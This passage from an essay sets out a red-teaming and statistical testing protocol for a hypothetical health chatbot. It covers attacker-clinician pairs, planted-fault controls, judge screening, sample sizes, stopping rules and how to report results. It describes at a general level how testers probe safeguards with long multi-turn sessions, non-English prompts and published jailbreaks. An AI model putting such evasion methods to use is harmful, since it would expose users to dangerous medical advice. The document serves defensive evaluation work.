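The protocol begins with a cheap automated screen, modelled on Timm and colleagues' proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques behind their leaderboard works reliably against it. They write that passing doesn't guarantee security, but failing shows that a developer has not installed defences its competitors already use. Their standard covers weapons and cyberattacks, so the company keeps the techniques but replaces the test requests with 20 health requests written by its clinicians. If the chatbot fails, the company fixes it before paying anyone to attack it.

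The company then hires 40 pairs, each with an experienced attacker and a clinician. Each pair works for 20 hours. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after about that long reviewing content. Thirty pairs, chosen at random, attack the real chatbot. The other ten attack a copy with planted faults, and no pair knows which version it has. The pairs start from scratch and don't share findings, so each pair's campaign counts as one trial. A campaign succeeds if the pair gets a usable answer to any of the 20 requests and can repeat it in a new chat. If each campaign had a 25 percent chance of success, the probability of three or fewer successes in 30 campaigns would be less than 4 percent, so the company sets its limit at three.

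The pairs choose their own attacks but must try at least six families of attack. They spend at least five hours on sessions of more than 50 turns and at least two hours in a language other than English.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes other conditions. Its hypothetical developer hires people for their record at evading safeguards and pays a bonus for success. None of them own shares in the company, since a shareholder might not want to delay a release. The testers know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would and can use anything an attacker could, including jailbreaks published online. Suspending their accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer tells them when it would have suspended an account and adds the time an attacker would need to get a new one.

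The planted faults should vary in kind and difficulty. One might appear in reply to a single message, another only in Spanish and a third only after 30 turns. The company decides in advance to treat the arm as inconclusive unless at least eight of the ten control pairs find a fault. It also records which faults each pair finds. If all ten find the single-message fault and none find the one that appears only after 30 turns, the 30 campaigns are weak evidence about long conversations, even if the overall detection rate is high.

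The 40 pairs would work 1,600 hours in total. According to Ofcom, OpenAI appears to have paid its outside experts on GPT-4 about $100 an hour. At that rate, the pairs would cost $160,000 before bonuses.

### Grading and stopping rules

Bullwinkel and colleagues have found language models reliable enough as judges for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, where the team relies on specialists. The company therefore uses a judge model only as a first screen. Two clinicians independently read every conversation it flags, and if they disagree, a third decides. None of the clinicians knows which version of the chatbot produced the conversation.

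To check the screen, the company mixes in 100 conversations with known serious failures and requires the process to catch at least 96. A process that caught only 90 percent on average would pass this check about 2 percent of the time.

The company must also decide how many failures it can accept and still make its claim. Allowing none requires the smallest sample, but a good chatbot may then fail the test by bad luck:

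| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 52,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 70,000 | 39% | 97% |

A chatbot ten times safer than the claim requires would therefore fail the smallest test about one time in four. The company can choose any row but has to do so before the test. If it plans 33,300 conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 52,700, a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

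The invented company allows no failures. It can stop early if a serious failure turns up, since it can then no longer make its claim, but it can't stop just because the results look good. In the adversarial arm, a pair stops when it succeeds or reaches 20 hours. The other pairs continue either way, because the claim depends on how many pairs succeed.

### After a failure

If one of the 33,300 conversations contains a serious failure, the company can't make its planned claim. It can still report the upper bound that the result supports, about 1 in 6,300, or 158 serious failures a month. It may repair the fault instead.

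After repairing the faults that the test finds, the company can't estimate the new failure rate by rerunning the same conversations. Suppose the chatbot has 60 different faults, each of which causes a failure once in 300,000 conversations. Together they cause one failure in 5,000 conversations, or 200 a month. The test would catch about six of the faults. If the company repaired those six and reran the same conversations, it would probably find no failures. But the other 54 faults would still cause about 180 failures a month, well above the limit of 100. A new random sample of the same size would probably reveal this by producing about five more failures.

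A repaired chatbot therefore needs a full new sample. The company also reruns the failed conversation, in several wordings, to check the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, which is a reason to retest more than the part that failed. In Clymer and colleagues' account, the developer also avoids training the chatbot on the red team's messages, except through the patching process it will use after release, because the chatbot might otherwise learn to resist those particular testers.

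If the company keeps repairing and retesting, the chatbot may eventually pass by luck. A chatbot whose failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing each round and a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five rounds. To allow two rounds and keep the overall chance at 5 percent, the company would need about 41,000 conversations in each. Any report should state how many rounds there were.

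Changes after release can also make a result invalid, even if nobody touches the software:

| Change | Claim about ordinary use | Claim about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model, new system prompt, new tools or memory | Test again | Test again |
| New or stricter filter | Test again | Keep the old successes in the count and run some new campaigns |
| Weaker filter | Test again | Test again |
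| New group of users, such as schoolchildren | Test again with their conversations | Still valid if the attackers are the same |
| New jailbreak online, or a much stronger model that attackers can use | Still valid | Test again |

If a stricter filter blocks a question about chest pain, the user may not learn that they need an ambulance, which is a serious failure under the company's rule.

### What published guidance adds

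The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar order of work. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or assess what developers have collected. The document's summary does not recommend a failure rate or sample size.

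Ofcom's ten good practices include setting a safety threshold, repeating the test after every major change and being ready to cancel a release. Ofcom lets each firm choose its own threshold. Experts told Ofcom that some firms don't fix the weaknesses they find because they are eager to launch, and that firms are less likely to act on weaknesses that take more than about 20 exchanges to expose. A health company can guard against both problems by stating in advance that failures in long sessions count and that the release depends on the result.

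Kaur's reporting template is the most detailed on statistics. Its 22 entries include the unit of trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the correlation between similar prompts, the success rate against a positive control and the strongest claim the test supports. Developers already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator.

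The template has no entry for the judge's error rates, the stopping rule, the system prompt or the filters. A company that filled in every entry could still mislead its readers if its judge missed half the failures, so the health company adds the missing items to its report. Kaur separately recommends publishing the decision criteria before the test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues are more helpful on the conversations themselves. They tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one and someone who says they intend to self-harm. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and the harm each could do. They also warn that frameworks are often too restrictive, and some developers told Ofcom that a standard might lock the field into one approach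 too early. The health company can standardise how it counts and reports failures without prescribing how its pairs attack.

### From testing effort to an estimate of risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims that people can check. For the health chatbot, three of these claims are that the sample resembles real use, that the scoring catches most failures, and that the company releases the version it tested. This structure makes it clear which steps in the argument have no evidence.

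Clymer and colleagues go further and convert red-team results into an estimate of harm. They consider people with little expertise who want to use a chatbot to cause large-scale harm, a project that takes weeks. The expected yearly harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. The red team's results change p(t). If an attacker needs 30 days with an unprotected chatbot, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the chance of success that the attacker would have reached on day 30 now comes on day 90.

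Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, and one in ten people who finish the work succeed. If the work takes 30 days with the unprotected chatbot and 40 percent of people would persist that long, there are two successes a year. If it takes 90 days with the protected chatbot and only 5 percent would persist that long, there are 0.25. If there would be 0.1 successes a year without any chatbot, releasing the protected one adds 0.15 a year.

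The estimate depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure. If 15 percent of people would persist for 90 days instead of 5 percent, the chatbot adds 0.65 successes a year, more than four times the original estimate. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, most of which they take from expert judgement. They say cautious choices can deal with the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

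The model is more useful for planning a response. In the example simulation, a universal jailbreak appears after release, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still need time to finish. A developer that keeps testing would act in time if it could fix the problem or restrict access within a month. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between measurements and decisions as the main benefit, because developers can make release decisions transparent by setting thresholds on test results.

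This reasoning doesn't suit most of the health chatbot's failures. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. A wrong dose can injure someone within hours of one reply, so the company can't count on having a month to respond. The company can use the structure of the safety case but should leave out the model of attackers' patience.

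### Can red teaming support safety claims?

Some critics think that red teaming can't support any claim of safety, partly because there is no common method. Ofcom found no agreed industry standard in 2024 and noted that exercises with different prompts can't show which of two models is safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who red team professionally, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and list standardisation as an open question. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the research pursues the wrong problems. It calls on researchers to test against clear product safety specifications, imitate realistic attackers and include defences such as account bans.

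The harshest critics call red teaming theatre, meaning that companies do it mainly to announce it. That is a fair description of a test whose result could not have changed the decision to release. The health company's test is different because the company has committed to a limit, and one serious failure would stop it from making its claim. A written protocol also largely answers the complaint about standards, at least for a single product. Comparing products from different companies would still require shared rules.

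A harder objection is that the result depends on who writes the failure rule. Tech Policy Press, in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety*, asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. If the health company dropped missed emergencies from its list of serious failures, an unchanged chatbot might pass, and no statistical method could correct for that. Outside clinicians and patients should therefore approve the rule before the test.

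Outsiders can review a test's method even when they lack the resources to repeat the test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, before releasing its gpt-oss models the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and recommend changes, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Kaur thinks the distinctive job of independent evaluators should be to judge whether a test's design can support the claim. But a reviewer whom the company chooses and pays is less independent than a regulator.

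Thirty separate red-teaming campaigns with a fixed time limit and a positive control give a success rate for campaigns of that kind. Some who value red teaming would use it only to find faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that it is not safety benchmarking, and techUK (2024), a trade body, reported that the British institute did not intend its evaluations as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". This view is right for an open-ended search, in which testers follow whatever looks promising and nobody counts the attempts, but too restrictive for the 30 campaigns. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves say that automated testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a particular failure is.

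Kaur, like Clymer and colleagues, accepts claims with stated limits. The case for such claims is strongest in the ordinary arm, because random sampling connects the test to expected use. In the adversarial arm, the claim holds only for attackers who resemble the testers in skill, time and methods. The 30 campaigns provide no upper bound for an attacker with a new technique, so in that case those who confine red teaming to finding faults are right. The weakness of relying on limited claims is that few companies have publicly met the conditions for making them. Kaur's review of nine documents suggests that most published results couldn't support even a modest one.

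### Three ways to state the results

The health company could describe its testing in several truthful ways. The weakest gives readers no way to judge the testers or estimate a failure rate:

> Before release, 60 specialists spent more than 1,100 hours trying to make our chatbot give dangerous advice. We fixed the problems they found.

A stronger statement gives the sample, the bound and what the bound means for users. It is sufficient for a claim about ordinary use if the sample is realistic:

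> We tested version 1.1 on 33,300 simulated conversations, chosen to match expected use, and found no serious failures under our published rule. If our scoring catches at least 90 percent of such failures, we can be 95 percent confident that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations of this kind. At one million conversations a month, there could still be up to 100 serious failures a month. This test did not cover deliberate attacks.

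The strongest statement admits to two successful attacks and a blind spot. It supports more than the others because readers can see what the testers were able to find, and when the results will stop applying:

> Outside clinicians approved our failure rule, limits and stopping rules before we began. Thirty pairs, each with an experienced attacker and a clinician, spent up to 20 hours attacking the chatbot, and two pairs succeeded. We are 95 percent confident that fewer than 20 percent of similar pairs would succeed in that time. Nine of ten other pairs found faults that we had planted in a copy, but none found the fault that appeared only after 30 turns, so our evidence about attacks in long conversations is weak. We blocked both successful attacks but still count them, and five new pairs then attacked the repaired version, 1.1, without success. In our first full test of ordinary use, we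 ran version 1.1 on 33,300 simulated conversations chosen to match expected use and found no serious failures. Our scoring caught 97 of 100 known failures. If it catches at least 90 percent of real ones, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations contain a serious failure, which could still mean up to 100 a month. Minor errors were about as common in 1,000 conversations with recruited people as in the simulated ones. Both claims will lapse if we change the model, system prompt, filters, tools or memory. The claim about ordinary use will also lapse if we open the chatbot to a new group of users, and the claim about attackers will lapse if a new jailbreak works against the chatbot.
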